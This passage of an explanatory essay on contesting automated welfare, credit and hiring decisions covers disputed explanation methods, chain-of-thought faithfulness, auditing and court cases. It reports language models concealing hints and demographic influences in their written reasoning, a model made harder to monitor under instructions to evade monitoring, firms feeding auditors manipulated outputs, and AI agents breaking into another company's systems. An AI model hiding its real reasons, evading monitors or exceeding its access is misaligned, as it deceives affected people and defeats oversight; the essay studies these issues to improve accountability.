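| Applicants in her trade | 2,100 | 5 | −1 | −16 |

The bank could truthfully tell her that the main reason was her income, or that it was her time in the job. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with simulated data. Comparing a person with everyone, instead of only with his own group, moved almost the whole contribution from one feature to the other. Methods designed for neural networks have the same weakness if they compare a person with a fixed baseline value. According to *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), a feature that matters with one baseline can become irrelevant with another.

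The official commentary on American credit rules already lets lenders compare a refused applicant either with all applicants or with people near the pass mark. A regulator could remove this choice by requiring one reference population. The regulator's selection would still be somewhat arbitrary, but lenders could no longer pick whichever comparison suited them in a particular case.

### When methods disagree about the same decision

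Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one person's result from a set of decision trees that predicted income from 12 features. The methods were two versions of SHAP, LIME and one based on counterfactual explanations. One version of SHAP attributed much of the result to the first feature, while the counterfactual method attributed the most to the ninth.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed for the paper, 84 percent had run into this problem in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features in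 the same order, and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also partly defends these methods. Many of them calculate different quantities, so their results should be expected to differ. A disagreement indicates an error only if both methods were supposed to measure the same thing in the same way. A developer who knows the methods can allow for this. But a refused applicant gets a letter in which the bank gives income as the main reason, without explaining which quantity it calculated or whom it compared her with. If the bank included those details, an expert with access to the model could at least check the calculation.

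Two models can also make the same prediction about a person for different reasons. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees) made the same prediction for 94 percent of people. SHAP's explanations of those shared predictions could still differ considerably between the two models. If a bank replaces its model and Greta gets the same refusal, last year's explanation may no longer apply.

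The most worrying test compared two classifiers of the same kind on a breast cancer dataset. One was trained properly and was right 96 percent of the time, while the other was trained on randomly assigned labels. Their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart, so a sensible-looking explanation is poor evidence that a model has learned anything sensible.

### Explanations between opponents

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative uses of explanations from adversarial ones. A developer looking for faults in her own model wants the most informative explanation and can try several methods. A bank that has refused someone a loan wants an explanation the applicant can't use against it. The bank chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the reference population, so it can often find such an explanation without stating anything false. On the German credit data behind Greta's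 case, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

The choice could also serve purposes unrelated to the dispute. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives a hypothetical example of a rejected job applicant who is told that she would have got an interview if she had known the programming language Python, and sees an advertisement for a Python course beside this explanation.

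The survey *SoK* (2023) describes research showing that a company can also deliberately make an auditor's explanation methods hide the influence of a sensitive attribute. It adds that manipulation is especially hard to detect when the company runs the explanation software itself and sends out only the results.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations cannot do what the law expects of them in a dispute. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can show that the bank picked the wrong reason. They think an examiner who is allowed to query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly.

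That is good advice for an examiner, but Greta usually can't query the model. The argument also applies less strongly to counterfactual explanations. Even if there is no fact about which feature mattered most, the bank's tree either would or would not have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. The bank could still pick which true counterfactuals to tell her. Letting her choose the tests, as Huang and Grote propose, would remove much of that danger, provided she can trust the bank to run them on the right model.

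Affected people might try to check the bank's explanations by pooling their letters. A LIME explanation or an anchor gives a simple rule that is supposed to match the model's decisions for people similar to the applicant, so checking it requires decisions on other people the rule covers. When a model uses many features, there may be very few such people. If the rule covers one person in a million, a group of 1,000 other applicants has only about a one in 1,000 chance of including anyone who could help check Greta's explanation. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that checking explanations this way can take an enormous number of cases, and concludes that someone would need more access to the model. This result does not cover SHAP, which does not define a group of similar people for whom its explanation should hold.

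Cryptography can help with part of the problem. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a bank first publishes a code that commits it to one fixed model without revealing the model. With each explanation, the bank then sends a mathematical proof that it applied LIME to that model with the agreed settings. In tests on small neural networks, a proof for standard LIME took at most a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, so the bank could send it with the notice. An advice center could check it for the applicant.

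This would stop a bank from explaining one model while using another, or from adjusting the settings for an awkward case. The bank could still choose a method that tends to produce harmless-looking explanations, unless a regulator chose the method for everyone. The proof also wouldn't show that LIME's simple approximation was close enough to the model to be useful.

### When a language model writes its own reasons

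Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text can leave out things that affected the answer, because a model does far more calculation than it writes down. Training often rewards correct or convincing answers without checking whether the reasoning accounts for them. The omissions may also depend on the task. A model may need to write out the steps of a hard calculation to get it right, but it can judge a résumé without writing out its steps, so the reasons it gives may be little more than a plausible justification.

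Researchers usually test whether an explanation shows what the model did by asking the model a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested models this way with biased prompts and found that the models followed the prompts' biases without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

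A larger test suggests that models differ widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, each once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of those answers, depending on the model. A model's maker and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The percentages are fairly rough, since three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

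Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hint. They appeared in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Part of the gap may be due to final answers being shorter. The gap still matters for contestation, because a decision-maker is more likely to send someone the final answer than the pages of reasoning behind it. If an agency uses a language model, it should keep the chain of thought and let the affected person see it.

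*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) used a test somewhat closer to welfare files than exam questions are. The researchers gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's own message or in a document the model had retrieved, such as an email chain or personal notes. The information either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it. The researchers then took the answers that followed the preference and counted how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

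All 15 models recorded this less often when the information came from a retrieved document, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Instructing the models to name the source of everything they relied on did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between messages and documents in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models recorded this less often for messages.

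The study's questions were about matters like a county vote on resettling refugees, not anyone's benefits. But a model that reads case files would get most of its information from documents, often indirectly. In a file like Rotterdam's, a caseworker's old comment about someone's appearance could influence a recommendation in the way these models were least likely to record.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) also tested decisions about people. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they gave models résumés that differed only in details signaling the applicant's race or gender. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 of the résumés when those details changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Across the models, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates. Earlier tests were too simple to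 reveal such effects, which were almost absent until the researchers added realistic details such as the company's name and a description of its culture.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loan decisions. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, citing a high debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In the pairs where the decision changed, it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of its responses. The refused applicant would have read an accurate statement about his debts and had no reason to suspect that anything else affected the decision.

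Arcuschin and colleagues caution that such an effect is not necessarily discrimination, and that rewriting an application can change more than the researcher intended. The race and gender effects they found all favored women and minority applicants, but other groups may do worse. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that language models favored female and Black job candidates but penalized disabled ones, a penalty that could affect someone like Kyle Behm.

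An average effect of 3.7 points also means that the sentence about religion made no difference to most applicants. To find out whether it affected a particular applicant's result, the bank would have to run his application many times with the sentence and many times without it. If the model refused him 45 times out of 50 with the sentence and 20 times out of 50 without it, that would be strong evidence that it did. A result of 26 against 24 would show very little. Neither this test nor the one that measured the average effect depends on the reasons the model gives.

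A model's estimate of what it would have decided without the sentence cannot be trusted. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to estimate what they would have decided without knowing a person's race and gender, and compared the answers with the models' decisions when that information was missing. The instruction reduced the differences between groups somewhat, but overall it moved the models' answers further from the decisions they made without the information. A decision-maker should therefore delete the information and rerun the case, even though asking the model would be easier.

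Reading the chain of thought for signs of prejudice is not a good substitute either. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, tested five models for 11 kinds of bias and found that bias in the reasoning was not strongly correlated with bias in the answers. Using a second model to monitor the first has had modest success. Gema and colleagues gave a monitor the full transcripts and asked it to judge how far each answer had followed a preference. The monitor rated an answer that had followed a preference above one that had not 71 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

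A chain of thought is therefore more useful as evidence against a decision than in its defense. An applicant has good grounds for a review if a bank's model wrote that it marked her down for her religion, but the absence of any mention of religion does little to show that it played no part. Even a mention may not be enough to overturn a decision. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models, sometimes only to note that they were irrelevant to the loan. Treating every mention as proof would penalize decision-makers for using the models that leave the fullest record.

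Newer models may leave a poorer record of their reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In a more detailed account quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, OpenAI called this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

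OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which its researchers told Astra to evade monitoring. A benefits agency would not give that instruction, so the tests do not show how often Astra would leave out a reason when assessing a claim. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. Even so, the tests show that an agency can't assume a more capable model will give a fuller account of its decisions.

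The design of the models may add to the problem. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

### Reading and altering a model's internal state

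Interpretability researchers study the numbers that a network computes while it processes an input, which they call activations. Karvonen and Marks used them to reduce the effects of race and gender in their hiring tests. To find how a model represented race, they recorded its average activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. When the model read a new résumé, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

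new activations = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activations, u is the direction scaled to length one, v·u measures how far the activations lie along it, and b is the midpoint. If v·u is 5 and b is 2, the edit moves the activations back by 3. After the edit, the differences in interview rates were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

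The models also treated applicants differently when the only clue to their race was membership of an alumni group at, for example, Howard University, a historically Black institution. Deleting the applicant's name would leave that clue in the file. The same edit reduced the difference, although the researchers had found the direction using separate texts that identified people's race more directly. A welfare file may contain dozens of such clues, and nobody could delete them all without removing information that the decision needs.

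Finding a concept inside a model doesn't show that the concept affected a decision. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found that a person's gender, race and social class influenced how models internally represented that person's competence, even where standard tests found no difference in the models' outputs. Changing those representations could change what the models did, so the finding is a good reason to keep testing. But a person could not use it to overturn a decision that would have been the same without that influence.

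In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described a more general tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It identifies concepts that a model's activations make it likely to put into words, whether or not it does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these concepts to the small part of a person's brain activity that she can describe and use in deliberate reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an openly available model, so the technique can be used outside Anthropic.

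In principle, such a lens might reveal that the concept of religion was active while a model assessed a loan application, even though its written reasons mentioned only debt. But MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens relies on the average effect of an activation across many contexts, and an average may not hold for one applicant's file. The lens also covers only the concepts the model is ready to express. Most of the model's processing happens outside them, so if the lens did not detect religion, that would not prove religion had no effect.

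To make a finding about one person, the examiner would also need the exact version of the model that made the decision and the file it used. She would have to suppress the concept of religion while the model processes that file and see whether a refusal becomes an approval. Since any disturbance might change a close decision, she should also suppress unrelated concepts by a similar amount and check that the refusal usually stands. She would have to repeat these tests enough times to rule out chance.

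A reviewer would also need to know how often the method is wrong. Researchers can measure this by planting a known cause and checking whether the method finds it. Arcuschin and colleagues tested their own method this way, though it compares a model's outputs rather than using activations. In 40 tests, they secretly instructed a model to favor or disfavor certain applicants, and the method detected 34 of these biases. This measures how often the method misses a general tendency in a model. A dispute about one person would require a similar test of whether the method can distinguish decisions that a planted bias changed from those it did not.

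Even then, rerunning the application without the religious sentence would usually be simpler than reading activations, and easier to explain at a hearing. Reading activations is more useful when the clues are scattered through a file. But it requires access to the model's internals, which an agency that rents a language model over the internet normally doesn't have.

### Using a model that people can read

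In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that decision-makers should use a model people can read from the start, such as a points table or a short list of rules, instead of explaining a complex one. She argues that a simple explanation of a complex model has to be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself. If explanations are wrong in a tenth of cases, a person who receives one can't tell whether hers is wrong.

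Rudin argues that readable models are often no less accurate than others when the data consist of meaningful features such as age, income or past offenses, contrary to the usual objection. Her best-known example predicts which defendants will be arrested again within two years: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and anyone with more than three earlier offenses. On data from a Florida county, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use and whose method is secret.

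COMPAS was not especially accurate, so matching it is not very demanding. But simple models have done about as well as complex ones elsewhere, as linear regression did against a random forest in Bordt and colleagues' test on diabetes data. Readable models can also be inaccurate, as the poor results of Greta's decision tree showed.

The accuracy lost by using a readable model therefore varies from case to case, and a decision-maker can't know the loss without building one and comparing it with the opaque model. Rudin's more moderate proposal is to require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This seems clearly worthwhile for welfare and credit, since developers already have the data and the comparison takes little work.

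A small loss of accuracy may also be worth accepting if readable reasons help people catch mistakes. Suppose an opaque model makes 90 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and a readable one makes 100. If reviews before the decisions take effect catch 30 percent of the opaque model's mistakes and 60 percent of the readable one's, the opaque model leaves 63 people with a wrong decision and the readable one leaves 40. These figures are invented, and nobody has established how much readability improves reviews of real decisions, but they show that the more accurate model can leave more people with a wrong decision.

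Readable models can still be unfair, but their unfairness is easier to find. A 19-year-old man who reads Rudin's rules can see that they would not predict an arrest for a woman with the same record, and he can object without testing the model. But a decision-maker who expects objections could replace sex with another feature that closely tracks it. Bordt and colleagues thought that readable models would probably be harder to manipulate than post hoc explanations, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this between parties with opposing interests.

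A points table also can't be applied directly to a nurse's notes or a medical scan. An agency could use a language model to fill in a form from the file and a readable rule to make the decision. The form might record that someone can't stand for more than ten minutes and cite the supporting page. The model could still get an entry wrong because of something irrelevant elsewhere in the file, but the person would not need to know why to contest it. She could look at the page, point out that the nurse had written two minutes, and ask the agency to apply the rule again.

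This works only if people can agree in advance on what the form should contain. It would probably work for home care, since Arkansas already assessed people with a fixed set of questions. This is much harder for a university judging how promising an applicant's personal statement is. A list of entries might leave out whatever made the statement good, and a model that judged it as a whole could give reasons that nobody can verify. A rejected applicant would then do better to ask for a person to read the statement again than to dispute the model's reasons.

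## What outside auditors can examine before a decision takes effect

An auditor could have found the worst fault in Michigan's MiDAS before the state switched the program on, without reading any code. The auditor could have tested it with an invented claimant who drew benefits in January and started a job in March. The program would have wrongly flagged her for working while she claimed.

Testing a system before use can protect everyone it would later affect, but it finds only the faults somebody thinks to test for. Once the system is running, an auditor can also estimate how many decisions are wrong by checking a random sample of those that have not yet taken effect against the files. When the auditor is examining a single disputed decision, such as which group Arkansas put Elder in, the task is to check whether that decision was right, and the error rate among other people hardly matters.

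### What an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by what the auditor can access. With black-box access, the auditor can choose inputs and see the outputs. With white-box access, she can examine the whole model, including its weights and activations, and retrain it. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind an output. Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results, and an auditor can have the entire model without any of these. Many journalists and researchers have only a list of past decisions and cannot run new cases, which is less than black-box access.

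| What the auditor has | What she can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions only | Whether some groups lose more often | Why they do, and whether the decisions were right |
| Queries | How invented cases fare, and what changes a result | Faults that none of her cases trigger |
| Training data and documentation | Where the data came from, and what the developers tested or ignored | Whether the running system matches the documents |
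| Model internals | What the model computes on the way to an output | Whether the policy and the training labels were sound |

Auditors can learn some facts only from documents or code. Rotterdam, for example, had a script for checking bias but never ran it, and an auditor could not have discovered this by querying the model, no matter how many times.

Casper and colleagues argue that queries can expose a fault but can never rule one out, because nobody can try every input. Much of their evidence comes from attacks on chatbots and image classifiers, where the main concern may be a single rare, disastrous output. A welfare agency often needs to answer a simpler question, such as whether its program refuses women more often than men.

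For that question, more queries help more than deeper access, according to an experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained 1,650 small classifiers, measured how far each one's average predictions differed between two groups, and trained neural networks to estimate that gap as an auditor would. Increasing the number of queries per estimate from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, provided the auditor's network was reasonably large. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone. These classifiers had only five features each, so the figures are a rough guide at best to a model with 315 features.

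Queries are much less useful against a company that cheats. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, partly because its results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee holds only if the company runs the auditor's cases through the system it actually uses. Goyal and colleagues simulated a company that instead reported the model's answer to a different, carefully chosen input. An auditor who saw only the predictions could do no better than guess which answers were honest, however many queries she had. Access to the raw score and all the hidden layers was still a weak defense, because she would rate a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one only about 69 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

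An examiner of one disputed decision needs different material. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to the system as deployed, which includes the logs, the instructions given to the model, the documents it retrieved and the actions it took, but not its weights or training data. An agency that rents a language model typically has this access. With it, an examiner can see which page of a claimant's file the model read, correct an error and rerun the case. The weights are useful mainly for finding out whether something irrelevant influenced the model, which is harder and requires the interpretability methods described earlier.

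Companies resist deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run tests remotely without copying the model, or work in a secure room on the company's premises. Auditors would have legal duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors. Outsiders will still miss some things. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a company's own staff have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behavior that never appears in controlled tests.

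*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers a different kind of audit, which checks whether the companies that build the most capable models keep them safe and secure. It reports that outsiders' access still depends on the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved. Even a thorough audit of this kind would not show a benefits agency whether the model misreads its medical notes, because that depends on the agency's own instructions and files.

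### Checking a sample of pending decisions

If a share p of decisions is wrong and an auditor picks n of them at random, the chance that she picks at least one wrong decision is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the decisions in a batch are wrong, a random sample of 59 has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one of them, because the chance that all 59 are correct is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5 percent. If only 1 percent are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of 299. The size of the batch makes little difference as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 59 files are about as informative for 100,000 decisions as for 10,000.

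If all 59 decisions are correct, the auditor can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5 percent. It could still be 4 percent, which would mean errors for 400 people in a batch of 10,000. If she finds one mistake, the rate could plausibly be as high as 8 percent.

The more harm a wrong decision would do, the larger the error-free sample an auditor needs. With the invented figures in the break-even test, suspending every decision was worthwhile if more than about 13 percent were wrong, and an error-free sample of 22 files would make a rate that high unlikely. When the harm was ten times as large, the threshold fell to 1.4 percent, and the auditor would need 213 error-free files before releasing the batch.

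These numbers are correct only if she recognizes every mistake she looks at. If 5 percent of the decisions are wrong and she catches only 60 percent of the mistakes she looks at, she needs to review 99 files instead of 59 to have the same chance of finding one. She also has to check each decision against evidence other than the program's own figures. A reviewer who accepted MiDAS's weekly wage figures would have agreed that the woman in the example was working in January.

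A random sample can easily miss a fault that affects few people. Michael Hill lost his TennCare coverage because the system put him in the wrong category, and the correct one was small. If such a category makes up 2 percent of a batch, a random sample of 59 people has about a 30 percent chance of including nobody from it. The auditor should therefore sample small categories separately.

The auditor should also sample mainly from the decisions that hurt people. The American government checks citizenship with a system called SAVE. By April 2026, it had run more than 60 million voters' records through an expanded version and flagged 21,000 people as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026). A random sample of 299 from all the records would have only about a one in ten chance of including anyone flagged, so an auditor worried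 about citizens losing their right to vote would draw all 299 from the 21,000 flagged records.

At an hour per file, two people could check 59 files in less than a week, which fits within the ten days' notice that food-stamp recipients get. But a clean sample is evidence about the batch as a whole. If Elder's file was not in the sample, her own assessment could still be wrong, and a letter from her pointing to a mistaken answer would be much better evidence of that. An agency should not use a clean sample to refuse her a suspension.

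### Proving that everyone got the same rule

An agency that knows which 59 files the auditor will open can correct those and leave the rest alone. The auditor should therefore choose the files herself, after the agency has committed to all its decisions. The agency can use cryptography to prove that it changed none of them afterwards.

The basic tool is a commitment, which the ExpProof system also uses. The agency combines the file containing its decision rule with a long random number and runs the result through a hash function, a standard program that turns any file into a short code. It publishes the code and keeps the file secret. Nobody can feasibly work out the rule from the code, but changing a single character of the rule would produce a different code. If a court later obtains the file and the random number, an expert can recompute the code to check whether the file contains the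 rule the agency committed to. The agency can commit to each person's data and result in the same way.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed combining commitments with zero-knowledge proofs. These proofs let an agency show anyone that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives a particular result, without revealing the rule or the data. The aim was procedural regularity, their term for an agency settling on a rule in advance and applying the same one to everybody. The proofs would also stop the cheating that Goyal and colleagues simulated, because a company that gave the auditor the result for a different input could not produce a valid proof for the input she had sent.

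Producing a proof takes much more computing than making the decision. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported that a proof took just under 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, one machine would need more than three months to prove 10,000 decisions.

The agency can avoid most of this work by committing to all 10,000 decisions and then proving only the 59 that the auditor picks, which would take less than 15 hours. If the agency had secretly used another rule for 5 percent of people, the auditor would have about a 95 percent chance of catching it.

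A consistently applied rule can still be wrong. Suppose Michigan had committed to the rules in MiDAS and sent a valid proof with every accusation. Most of the fraud findings that the program made alone would still have been false. A proof also does not show that the data are true, so it would not have helped someone with another person's debt in her record. She would learn only that the agency had not singled her out, and she would still need to see her data and the reasons for the decision in order to contest it. If a caseworker had used his own judgment, the agency would have no fixed rule that it could prove it had followed.

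### Who hires the auditor

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using some automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions until an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) that the audit must date from within a year before the tool's use.

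The outside auditor only calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, and divides each group's rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 40 percent of white men, the highest rate, and 28 percent of Black women, the ratio for Black women is 0.7. The employer has to publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum, and DCWP's published guidance does not require an employer to act on a bad result. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that these audits measure only one kind of bias, by race and gender. The personality test that kept Kyle Behm out of work could have done well in such an audit, because the audit doesn't cover disability or check whether the scores predict anything about the job.

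Many employers may never commission an audit. The same study checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool falls under the law, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had found one, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The violations were not proven, but a difference that large suggests that DCWP's reviews were missing a lot. The Comptroller also criticized how the department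 took in complaints. The department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The employer or its software vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must not have helped build the tool or have a financial interest in its maker, but an auditor who reports embarrassing ratios might not be hired again the next year.

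How auditors are chosen, paid and checked seems to affect how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. A city could try the same arrangement for audits of hiring tools by charging employers a fee and choosing the auditors itself.

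California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in February 2025, would create a state registry of AI auditors. In the version described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), auditors would have to enroll with a state agency and meet minimum standards in any AI audit that a state law requires. The public could report auditors' misconduct, and the agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the program, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The software industry's trade group opposed the bill. By March 2026 the bill, which had not yet become law, also prohibited conflicts of interest, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

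A registry would let the state discipline careless or dishonest auditors, which New York's law largely doesn't provide for. But those versions of the bill set standards for audits that other laws require, and enrolling auditors doesn't by itself delay a decision or change who picks the auditor.

### Halting a whole system

The Dutch government lost its fraud-detection system, SyRI, largely because it would not let outsiders check it. SyRI linked up to 17 categories of data from tax, benefit and other agencies and produced reports on people who might be worth investigating. Several civil-society groups sued in March 2018. The government told the court that the system used a simple decision tree that gave points for each sign of possible fraud and flagged anyone above a cutoff. It refused to disclose those signs or the model, arguing that people would change their behavior to avoid detection.

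In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges wrote that they could not verify the government's description of SyRI. They accepted that fighting welfare fraud could justify interfering with people's privacy, but held that the law violated the right to private life because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". They also objected that no independent party reviewed a project as a whole before it began. The members of the body that advised on projects represented organizations with an interest in catching fraud.

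The groups did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged a single person. The court's reasoning also leaves some room for secrecy. The court faulted the law for giving no insight into the model, "or at least" no other safeguards to compensate for the lack of insight. A revised law might therefore have survived if an independent auditor had examined the secret model and the data before each project, though the court did not say this would be enough.

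The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect but refused to order the government to disclose the risk models or destroy all the data it had collected. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued.

The expanded SAVE system ran for 13 months before a court stopped it. The Department of Homeland Security launched it in May 2025, and at least 25 states used it to check their voter rolls, according to AP's *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (2026). On June 22, 2026, a federal judge set the changes aside. She ruled that the agencies had broken laws protecting Social Security and other personal records, and had not given the public the required notice and opportunity to comment, as MeriTalk's *Judge Blocks Trump Administration Expansion of SAVE Verification Database* reports. As in the Arkansas ruling on home-care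 hours, the agencies' failure to consult the public helped stop the whole system, and no voter had to prove that her own result was wrong. NPR noted that the government could appeal.

By the time of the ruling, some states had already cancelled the registrations of citizens whom SAVE had wrongly flagged, and setting aside the federal system does not by itself restore those registrations. If states had been required to wait before cancelling a registration until the flagged voter had received a letter and had time to send proof of citizenship, these citizens could have stayed on the rolls while the lawsuit continued.

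Regulators can also stop a system without waiting for a lawsuit. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can ban an organization from processing personal data. In August 2020, Austria's authority used this power to order the public employment service to stop using a program that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work. The ban was to take effect at the start of 2021, but a court overturned it in December 2020, and in 2023 a higher court sent the dispute back for another decision.

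Halting a system protects people who never open their letters or wouldn't know how to object. But it usually requires a lawsuit or an investigation that takes months or years, and it also stops correct decisions. Suspending the decision in one person's case can begin with a phone call. A household on food stamps can keep its benefits until a hearing without showing that anything is wrong with the program or even with its own case.

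How much harm a halt does also depends on whether the system grants benefits. SyRI only selected people for investigation, so nobody lost a benefit when it stopped. Tennessee's TEDS also approves applications, and a court that shut it down completely would leave new applicants without coverage until staff could process their cases by hand. A narrower order could stop TEDS from ending anyone's coverage until an auditor had checked a sample of the pending terminations, but let it keep approving people who qualify.

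## Who appeals, and how well reviewers correct errors

Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's own Medicare coverage, often require approval, called prior authorization, before a patient can have expensive treatment. In 2024, the insurers refused 4.1 million of these requests in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research organization KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed their decisions at least partly in 80.7 percent of those appeals.

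Insurers use software to handle some of these requests, but the official figures do not separate its decisions from those that staff made alone. The figures are still useful for studying appeals because they cover millions of decisions that patients had a right to challenge.

### From the notice to an appeal

To appeal, a patient has to understand the refusal, decide it is worth disputing, and send in evidence, often while she is ill. People can drop out at any step. Many of the people Michigan accused never got the letter, and Carlissa Caudill in Tennessee got hers but could not tell what the agency had overlooked. Others don't appeal because the refusal was right, or because their doctor has found another treatment. The Medicare figures do not show how many people fall into each group.

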